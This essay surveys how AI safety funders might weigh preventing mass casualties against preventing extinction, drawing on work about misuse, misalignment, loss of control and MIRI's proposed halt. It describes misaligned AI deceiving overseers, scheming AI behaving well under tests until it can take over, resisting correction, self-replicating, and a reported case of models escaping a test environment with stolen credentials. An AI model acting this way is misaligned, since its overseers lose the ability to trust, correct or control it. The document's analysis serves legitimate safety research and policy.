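# AI safety work that prevents mass casualties, extinction, or both

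## The two aims and the five kinds of safety work

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of that harm is relatively modest, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. For the most severe harms, people in the field pursue two overlapping aims. The mass-casualty aim is to prevent events that kill many people, from dozens to millions, without ending humanity. The extinction aim is to prevent human extinction or another equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

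Hardly anyone rejects either aim outright, but which one matters more becomes a practical question once somebody has a budget. Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two projects. The first would measure whether AI models can coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The second would investigate whether a model that behaves well under testing would still behave well when nobody was checking. A company faces a similar choice when it divides its safety staff into teams, and so does a government when it decides what a new AI institute will work on. They need to settle which aim comes first only if the two aims would lead them to choose different projects.

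### Who the adversary is

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, draw the contrast by asking who, if anyone, has bad intent. For Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, misuse is the case where the user is the adversary: a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is the case where the AI is the adversary: a system gives its human overseers confident answers that survive their scrutiny, although it has the information to tell that the answers are wrong. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The level they plan for is a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

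Shah and colleagues call a harm misalignment when its cause lies in the AI system or its training, and a mistake when its cause lies in facts about the world that nobody gave the system. A joke about death told to a user at a funeral is a mistake if the system had no way to tell where the user was. They set aside mistakes and what they call structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, firms and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

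The work is sorted by adversary because the defences differ. A developer tries to block bad users' access to dangerous abilities by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests, vetting customers and guarding the model against theft. To defend against a bad model, the developer first tries to train it to pursue the intended goals. In case that fails, the developer also limits the model's permissions, logs its actions and monitors it constantly. Both sets of defences include monitoring and access control.

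Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of itself. Their definition of misuse covers only harm that goes against the developer's wishes, so it leaves out harm that a developer or a government intends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a few people in charge of an obedient and extremely capable system could use it to subjugate everyone else. The broader definition of misuse, harm that any person deliberately causes with AI, includes this case.

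### Takeover and loss of control

An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. The usual argument that misalignment could lead to a takeover, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present it, starts from a system with almost any goal its designers didn't want. Power and resources help with nearly every goal, a claim called the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that could overpower humanity would therefore have a reason to do so, even if it felt no hostility toward people, because nobody could then interfere with its goal.

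A takeover need not kill anyone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, combines extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species in a single question. The extinction aim covers both outcomes, but the mass-casualty aim, taken literally, does not cover a takeover without deaths.

Loss of control is a looser term for situations in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers disagree about how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include a loss lasting only a few hours. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,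 Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Even a permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity among the other possible outcomes.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, deal with this spread by grading it. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, with economic damage standing in for both. Three grades came out:

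- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, below the economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as a national one.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Discussions of the two aims tend to leave out the middle grade. For example, if an AI system disabled hospitals across a country for a month, with no malicious person behind it, that would be a misalignment disaster and would still fall under the mass-casualty aim.

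### Why extinction might count for more than its deaths

The best-known argument is a thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger gap between peace and the 99% war. They are right if only the number of deaths matters, since at today's population the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the total war about 80 million more. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the total war would destroy all the history still to come. He added that someone who cares about science, art and progress towards a just world, rather than the sum of future happiness, has the same reason to agree,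 since the highest achievements probably lie ahead. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes another argument, that humanity deserves conserving as a valuable thing that already exists.

Others don't accept this. *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, a 2024 paper on design, objects that future people are hypothetical, unlike people alive today, and may never exist if present suffering goes unaddressed. Crisp (2021) argues in *Would extinction be so bad?* that the amount of suffering on Earth makes the value of its continued existence an open question. Mogensen discusses the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that it would be better if there were no more people at all, and other writers who question whether human survival is good, given what humans do to animals.

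Most of these objections don't make the deaths themselves matter less. A funder who gives no weight to unborn generations still has about eight billion living people to protect from extinction, but can't count the far greater value that Parfit's argument places on future generations.

### Five kinds of work

**Alignment research** is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. A central difficulty is judging answers that are beyond the judge's understanding. In one method that Shah and colleagues describe, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers so that a human can catch errors they would otherwise miss.

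**Weight security** protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and a modest amount of further training will often remove its safeguards. Companies therefore try to limit how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval, and to make the computers that store them harder to break into.

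**Compute governance** means rules and controls on the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Examples include export controls on advanced chips and a duty to report very large training runs. Governments can count chips more easily than code or ideas because chips are physical goods.

**Biosecurity safeguards** make it harder to create or spread a dangerous pathogen with AI's help. They include refusals and filters in the model, as well as measures outside it, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA by the firms that sell it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

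**Release restrictions** limit who can use a model or which of its abilities they can use. A developer may offer risky functions only to vetted users, or withhold a model altogether. At the other extreme, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them.

The table below sorts these by the harm that each targets on its face.

| Kind of work | Harm it targets | Reason |
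|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Takeover | It tries to give the system the goals its developers intend |
| Weight security | Misuse | It keeps thieves from running a copy without safeguards |
| Compute governance | Both | It limits who can build powerful systems, and how fast anyone can |
| Biosecurity safeguards | Misuse | They stand between a person and a pathogen |
| Release restrictions | Misuse | They keep dangerous abilities from people likely to abuse them |

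These entries reflect the purpose of each kind of work, and evidence about what the work achieves may well change some of them. The entry for weight security looks the least settled, because measures that prevent people from stealing a model might also prevent a misaligned model from copying itself elsewhere. The entry for alignment research could change too, since an obedient model also obeys people who want to cause harm, unless someone has trained it to refuse.

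The table alone also doesn't show what to fund for either aim. Work on misuse and work on takeover can each serve both aims, although pairing misuse with mass casualties and takeover with extinction is a reasonable first guess. A person could in principle use AI to make a pathogen that leaves no survivors. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that engineered pandemics account for a fifth of the total risk to humanity's future this century. If that is roughly right, a funder who cares only about extinction has a reason to pay for biosecurity. A funder who cares only about mass casualties has some reason to pay for alignment research, because a misaligned system could kill thousands before engineers shut it down.

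### Values and probabilities

Two funders who accept everything so far can still fund different work. They may value outcomes differently or disagree about how likely takeover is. It helps to know which, because different things would change their minds in each case.

The funders could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that people survive, and whether a takeover without deaths should be grouped with extinction. This is a dispute over values, so no experiment on an AI model will settle either question.

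Whether takeover is likely is mostly a question of fact, though a hard one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take seriously two objections to the standard argument. The first, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that seizing extreme amounts of power may serve a system's goals no better than holding a moderate amount, and the attempt has downsides. They reply that these downsides could be small for a system far more capable than people, and that a system whose goals have no natural stopping point would always benefit from more resources. The second objection is that a trained system may have a collection of habits, triggered by different situations, rather than a single goal to maximise. They reply that such a system could probably still plan, and that the habits training selects for usefulness could include seizing power. These replies defend the argument without showing that takeover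 is probable, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that establishing the argument would take extensive empirical evidence.

That evidence is thin so far. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-replication. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the studies point towards the danger, but they rely on artificial settings and on models from mid-2025 or earlier.

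The disagreement over values matters most to people who think takeover is improbable. If takeover had an even chance of happening within twenty years, and would probably be deadly, concern for people now alive would be enough to make preventing it a high priority for anyone, and Parfit's billion years would hardly matter. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the case for spending heavily to prevent it rests almost entirely on the value of future generations.

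Uuk and colleagues advise understaffed regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to pull resources away from risks with stronger evidence. They also warn that a risk with a complicated chain of causes tends to look less well supported than a simple one, even when it is just as serious. Tests of how well a model persuades people, or whether it can copy itself to other machines, inform judgements about both misuse and loss of control, so a regulator can fund them without first deciding which worry is greater.

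## The view that both aims call for the same work

Some researchers and policy writers think that most AI safety work that helps prevent mass casualties also helps prevent extinction, and vice versa. If they are right, a funder seldom has to choose between the two aims. Nobody has set this view out as a single doctrine, but support for it comes from people working on quite different problems, including the design of defences.

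### Ngo's case against the distinction

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk drawing on his research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. His argument depends on AI systems becoming agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so that a person will misuse one by "telling it to go off and do something autonomously". After that instruction, the agent's behaviour may look much like that of an agent that set out on its own. In July 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of an internal test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials, as human hackers also do.

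Ngo then paired technical problems from the two sides. Developers worried about misalignment can use much of the same infrastructure to monitor what a model does as developers worried about misuse use to monitor what users do with it.

Ngo's second pair is deceptive models and backdoors, which both involve hidden behaviour. A deceptive model behaves well until some situation makes it switch to a different plan. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that a particular input triggers. In both cases, certain inputs radically change the model's behaviour, and the defender wants to discover this before the model receives one of them. Ngo also compared secret messages between AI systems with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In both, a person or another AI system gives a model an input that leads it to do harm.

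The monitoring pair is the most convincing. The backdoor comparison is useful because researchers can plant a backdoor and check whether a detector finds it, but the comparison may not hold completely. An attacker's trigger can be as simple as a code word, while a deceptive model might respond to any sign that nobody was watching, and might also try to evade the detector. Some defences also work only on the first instruction, the step that Ngo plays down. For example, vetting customers can stop a person from setting an agent to work on an attack, but can't stop an agent from attacking without being told to.

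Some disasters require both a careless or selfish person and a misaligned system. In *Misalignment and misuse*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) imagines a man who builds a great business with AI while a misaligned system gains control of the future, both at everyone else's expense. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. If so, work that stopped either the man or the system would prevent the disaster.

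Ngo's argument supports the view less when it comes to governance. He pointed out that the right policy on biological weapons can reverse depending on who is building them. If the concern is terrorists, releasing open models looks dangerous. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, so open models might help defenders more. Similarly, a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas poses a different problem from one deployed throughout a major military.

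Ngo therefore suggested the concept of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Defenders would mostly not need to know who was in charge of the coalition, but they would need to know its size. People who worry about small coalitions fear AI spreading too widely, while those who worry about large ones fear AI being concentrated in a few hands. Two funders who adopted this idea could pay for the same monitoring tools and still disagree about open-weight models.

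### A joint statement from two opposed camps

In April 2025 two widely read works gave very different forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, forecasts that AI will radically transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. That November the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). In it they recall that three of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none.

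They jointly endorse these measures:

- Fund alignment research, including work on reading a model's written reasoning, understanding its internal workings and supervising it on hard tasks.
- Keep current AI systems from controlling critical systems on their own, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors evaluate models during and after training, and strengthen protection for whistleblowers.
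- Build enough expertise in government to evaluate models and follow what the industry is doing.
- Watch for a company making very rapid progress in secret, especially by using AI to automate AI research.

Both camps think that developers have not solved alignment and that tests will often miss misalignment. Kapoor and colleagues write, "People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and act accordingly." They want safeguards that work even if alignment fails, including never giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe.

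Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the *AI 2027* authors about how long such safeguards would last. Kapoor and Narayanan call alignment helpful and expect other controls to help manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* authors accept this for weaker systems, but they think solving alignment is extremely important for what the essay calls strong AGI, because they expect the other controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes that control without alignment is enough.

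People can agree on the shared list and still disagree about how much to spend on alignment research now. The agreement concerns the next few years, and everyone who signed it thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their outlook had failed. But alignment research takes time, so anyone who expects it to be indispensable in the 2030s has a reason to spend heavily on it now. Someone who expects other safeguards to hold can support the same research with a much smaller budget.

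### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would pay for

A government could avoid part of this argument by asking only what its present citizens should be willing to pay. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes "even if future generations do not matter at all". They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining risk estimates by Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

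Their proposed package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes vaccine prototypes, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least five in nine, so the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it would save an expected 181,500 lives.

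US agencies already put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all of it arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year:

0.00055 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the package costs.

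The weakest input is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is a guess, though a modest one. If we count only benefits to living Americans, the package would break even at about 0.08 points. They think 0.5 is a better estimate, and with less cautious values for the other inputs too, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

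A second weakness matters more for comparing the two aims. The method measures benefits by deaths avoided, and Shulman and Thornley assume that every catastrophe included in Ord's 10% risk from AI would kill at least 5 billion people. Preventing an AI takeover that left most people alive would add almost nothing to the total, although the extinction aim covers such takeovers.

They acknowledge that their approach stops short of what longtermists want. They use "longtermists" to mean people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. A policy based on the overwhelming value of future generations would also pay for refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, though these would save few of the people now alive. It would fund preventive measures too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. It would probably also move money from nuclear risk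 to AI and pandemics, because Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%.

Shulman and Thornley think that this extra spending would reduce extinction risk only a little, since the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each new one has less risk left to remove. Suppose the risk from engineered pathogens is 1%, and that safer research and a detection network would each halve it. The first one adopted would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the second only a quarter of a point. They also argue that voters would reject the heavy taxes and cuts to social programmes that a strongly longtermist policy could require. Longtermists could instead try to persuade the public to pay for refuges. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, that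 would justify spending $1.65 billion annually.

### Low-regret lists

Policy writers have looked for measures that would be worth having under many forecasts. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded with 23 "low-regret" recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They list both loss of control and new capabilities that help attackers more than defenders, as in biology, among the dangers of AI systems taking over AI research.

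They set five conditions for a recommendation. It should aim only at serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if the feared risks prove unlikely. It should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Several of the measures serve both aims. An $80 million-a-year early-warning system for pathogens would be useful whether an outbreak came from a terrorist, an AI system or nature. Fist and colleagues also want the government to build a highly secure computing cluster, mainly to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights. They add that developers could test models there with less risk of the models escaping. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the range of recommendations, writing in *Import AI 468* (2026) that they would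 give countries more options.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, made a similar case in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. According to the published summary, he thinks many measures against catastrophe would also make AI products more reliable and reduce harms that people already suffer, so governments can pursue them without relying on one prediction about the future.

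### Order and budget

Two people can endorse the same list of recommendations and still disagree about how much to spend on almost every one. The joint essay has no ranking and no budget. Fist and colleagues put prices on some of their recommendations but don't rank them, and some of the agreement arises because their five conditions exclude the most disputed proposals. A costly slowdown of all AI development, which might be worthwhile only if takeover is likely, would fail at least two of the conditions. Some of the remaining recommendations are still contentious, such as more electricity and more data centres for American AI, which a funder who feared takeover might well regret supporting. Fist and colleagues answer that a larger American lead would allow more time to manage the risks.

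Shulman and Thornley do give a rough budget, and it shows how far spending can drift from a ranking by extinction risk.

| Threat | Cost of the proposed measures over ten years | Ord's estimate of existential risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | About $300 billion | 3% |
| Nuclear war | Up to $10 billion | 0.1% |
| AI | Up to $10 billion | 10% |

AI gets about 3% of the money, although it accounts for most of the existential risk in the table. This doesn't prove that the split is wrong, since a cheap measure can remove a lot of risk. But the calculation tests the package as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a government should spend the next billion dollars on alignment research or pathogen detection. *Radical Optionality*, another set of early steps for governments, has the same problem to a greater degree. It starts from the premise that, if transformative AI may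 be near, virtually anything that improves the odds even slightly is worth its cost. That may be true, but it doesn't help a finance ministry choose between measures.

Government capacity and skilled people are limited, as well as money. Brundage argues in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that governments are so far behind that they can at best hope to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort they would have made in a slower-moving world. Fist and colleagues say that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how others use their AI chips. Hiring ten of them for one project means prioritizing it over other work they could do.

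People who hold the shared-work view can reasonably reply that governments neglect nearly all of this work, so both aims call for more of everything. Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. That figure rests on an estimate for 2020 and is surely out of date, but the $10 billion they propose spending over a decade would be at least ten times as much per year. A funder devoted to either aim would support that increase.

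They can also leave some disputes until there is evidence to settle them. Fist and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on thresholds for dangerous automated research. People who expect slow progress can accept these thresholds because they don't expect anyone to reach them. Kapoor and colleagues say they are working on measurements that would show early on which camp's predictions are coming true.

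The reply works best for a national government, which can pay for both pathogen detection and alignment research and loses little by not ranking them. A foundation with money for one project, or a company assigning its few best safety researchers, still has to choose. The choice also gets harder to put off as strong AGI approaches, because *AI 2027* predicts that the safeguards that don't depend on alignment will start failing around then.

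## The view that preventing AI takeover must come first

Some people in the field find this choice easy. They would put money and researchers into preventing AI takeover first, and leave misuse with whatever remained. Their argument has four steps:

1. Extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's future, is far worse than any disaster from which people can recover.
2. Misaligned AI is the likeliest cause of such a loss.
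3. The work that prevents takeover is harder than the work that prevents misuse, and it gets less effort.
4. Misuse work should therefore come second.

Parfit's comparison of the two wars is the usual support for step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are claims of fact, and people dispute both.

Difficulty is also an odd reason to give a problem more money. The next million dollars probably achieves more on a problem that few people work on, but it achieves less if the problem is hard. Suppose a funder who cares only about extinction accepts Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and a million dollars would remove a thousandth of the pandemic risk. The money should go to AI only if it would remove at least three ten-thousandths of the AI risk. If the AI estimate were 90%, one thirty-thousandth would be enough. So a funder who thinks takeover very likely can justify spending on it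 even if progress is very slow, and the argument depends mostly on step 2.

### Why misaligned AI might be the likeliest cause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, makes the most confident case. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, including science and war.

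Developers don't write a model's goals into it directly. They adjust its weights until it behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who crave sweet and fatty food. That craving led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Those who hold this view argue that a superintelligent system could likewise pursue something that only resembled its training target, and that it would resist correction because new goals would stop it from achieving its current ones.

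MIRI doesn't expect tests to catch an AI that would try to take over, because the AI would be tested when it had no real chance of succeeding. Even a fairly unintelligent scheming AI would know to behave well until it had that chance. Developers would therefore get only one test under real conditions, and they couldn't learn from failing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the same case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book with such a title should be full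 of evidence and isn't. (They have a stake in the matter, since critics accuse their own company of endangering the world.)

Researchers also disagree about the underlying assumption. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. About half agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, while 37% agreed that future systems will be tools without goals of their own. Only a tenth of those invited replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession, but they do show that the 90% estimate is far from settled.

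### Stein-Perlman's review of company safeguards

Step 3 has a more practical defence. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a site that grades AI companies on safety. In August 2025 he reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were doing once they could no longer say their models lacked dangerous abilities. All four had recently said that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that each company then had to stop extremists from getting help through its own service and from stealing the weights.

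He found the first job partly done. Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans that relied on classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers, and decent evidence that these were hard to get past. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them, and its model still answered direct requests about making the nerve gas sarin. He acknowledges that xAI may have meant its filters to be narrow.

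Security was worse. Anthropic claimed to keep out organised criminals, but its standard didn't cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the model weights. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic added this exception just before the standard took effect, presumably because it couldn't meet the original standard. He thought xAI's claim to keep out hackers was very implausible.

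He then argues that both jobs are much easier than the ones ahead, which are preventing harm from misaligned models and protecting weights against states. He gives several reasons for ranking misuse through a company's service low:

- Developers largely know how to prevent it.
- A company only has to avoid adding to the help that extremists can already get from open-weight models, stolen models and models with weak safeguards.
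- People will notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and in the worst case companies can stop offering their models widely.

By contrast, he found the plans for misalignment thin. Anthropic promised that once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher there, it would write a case that they were safe. He thought Google DeepMind's plan was good in outline but had too little detail to be credible. OpenAI's plan mixed sensible and confused ways to show that a system was safe, and he expected the company to choose the confused ones. xAI planned to measure how often its models lied or flattered and train them to be more honest, which would miss a model that schemed subtly. He ranks state-level theft with takeover because a developer racing against rivals who can steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research has no time to be careful.

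Some of his reasons for ranking misuse low are weak if they are meant to cover all misuse work. When extremists can get help from open-weight models, another classifier on a company's service is less useful, but screening DNA orders is more useful because it works whichever model they used. And if the aim is to prevent mass casualties, "everyone will notice" is little reassurance if people notice because an attack has killed thousands. His reasons are a stronger case against spending heavily on one company's filters than against biosecurity.

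### How companies and funders divide their effort

Stein-Perlman compares safeguards and plans but gives no budgets or staff numbers. MIRI calls the industry's efforts to align superintelligence "minimal", also without giving figures. Its main example is OpenAI, which announced a team for this work in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said OpenAI had severely under-resourced it. This is significant evidence, but it comes from one company more than two years ago.

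Published plans are only a rough guide to effort. Stein-Perlman credits Anthropic with good work on misalignment, although he finds its written policy thin. Companies also wrote detailed biology safeguards partly because their models had reached the point where company policies called for them, but were further from the point that called for misalignment safeguards. Fist and colleagues estimate that few people work on verifying chip use, which a halt would require. This suggests that the work is neglected, but the estimate covers only one specialty on one side of the comparison.

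Ngo argued that monitoring can serve both purposes, so anyone counting the effort spent on each would have to decide how to classify a monitoring team. The claim that takeover work gets less effort may well be right, but its advocates base it on the impressions of informed observers and give no reliable figure.

### The case for a halt

MIRI accepts that if alignment is as hard as it believes, more money for alignment research may not help much. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution that doesn't kill everyone. The organisers would have to pick out the few experts able to recognise a fatal flaw, and be willing to reject every proposal at first. MIRI thinks the science could take several generations of researchers, so it wants more time above all.

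Two members of its Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. (This is Peter Barnett, and the agenda speaks for the team, not for MIRI as a whole.) They rate each for several dangers, including these two:

| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
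| Off switch and halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, then use them | Low | Low |
| US national project | The US races to superintelligence under tight security | High | Low |
| Light touch | Leave most decisions to companies | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states deter or wreck each other's projects | Medium | Low |

The ratings are the team's own judgements. The second row best shows why they put takeover first. A government could keep powerful AI away from every terrorist and still lose control of the AI it had built.

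MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, which describes the world as of April 2026, calls a global halt "the only sufficient response". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, shows how a halt could work. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at full speed, would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a group hiding a smaller cluster would make slow progress. An international agency could grant exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

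Yudkowsky and Soares oppose even a joint international project to build superintelligence. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they compare it to a collaboration of alchemists, who still couldn't turn lead into gold. But they think a ban could be narrow, and write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that it needn't take away today's chatbots.

Governments haven't agreed to anything like this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a similar agreement led by the United States and China, but concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Barnett and Scher therefore ask governments to build the off switch now and debate later whether to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller first steps like this because they think the situation is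 already out of control.

A funder who accepts all of MIRI's forecasts and agrees that only a halt would suffice still needs a way to rank the measures that fall short of one. Such a measure can be worth paying for if it makes disaster a little less likely while no halt is in sight.

### What MIRI still values

Barnett and Scher do get down to particulars, though, and a surprising amount of the usual list survives:

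- **Control of chips.** Governments would need to know where the large clusters are and what people run on them.
- **Security.** Stolen weights and research secrets would bring more competitors to the frontier and make racing worse.
- **Limits on open release.** Once enough people hold a sufficiently capable model, nobody can enforce a halt.
- **Emergency plans.** Governments and companies should know how they would shut down an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control.
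- **Defences against an escaped system.** One of their examples is pathogen screening, which is normally a biosecurity measure.
- **Alignment research.** They count it among the things that reduce the danger. In a 2024 strategy update MIRI kept funding it, while growing more pessimistic that it would bear fruit unless policy bought more time.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has kept working on this list. In July 2026 it posted a project on limiting the connections between chips to verify that nobody is using them for training.

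On this view, measures that leave companies free to continue developing AI lose value. Barnett and Scher ask what transparency governments should require and how to reduce racing between companies, but they treat such light rules as ways to make a very unsafe path somewhat better, or to get off it. The two camps in Asterisk both endorsed disclosure and outside audits, which would matter to Barnett and Scher mainly if they led to a power to stop development.

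Yudkowsky and Soares are stricter about adding other causes to a campaign. In *Aligned to whom?*, they write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity." They are discussing whose values a superintelligence should follow, but the same rule would count against a treaty that also tried to deal with chatbot misuse.

### Whether misuse work gets in the way

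Step 4 matters only where preventing misuse and preventing takeover compete. Someone who works on misuse can reply that the two mostly don't compete, because misuse work builds testing teams, secure computers and legal duties that takeover prevention will need anyway. This reply is partly right, to a different degree for each of the three.

Securing model weights against extremists also helps prevent AI takeover, but it doesn't go far enough. On the five-level security scale that Stein-Perlman uses, he thinks level 3 is appropriate for current models, given what criminals could do with stolen weights. Keeping out states requires level 5. A company worried only about extremists has no reason to pay for levels 4 and 5, which he cares about most.

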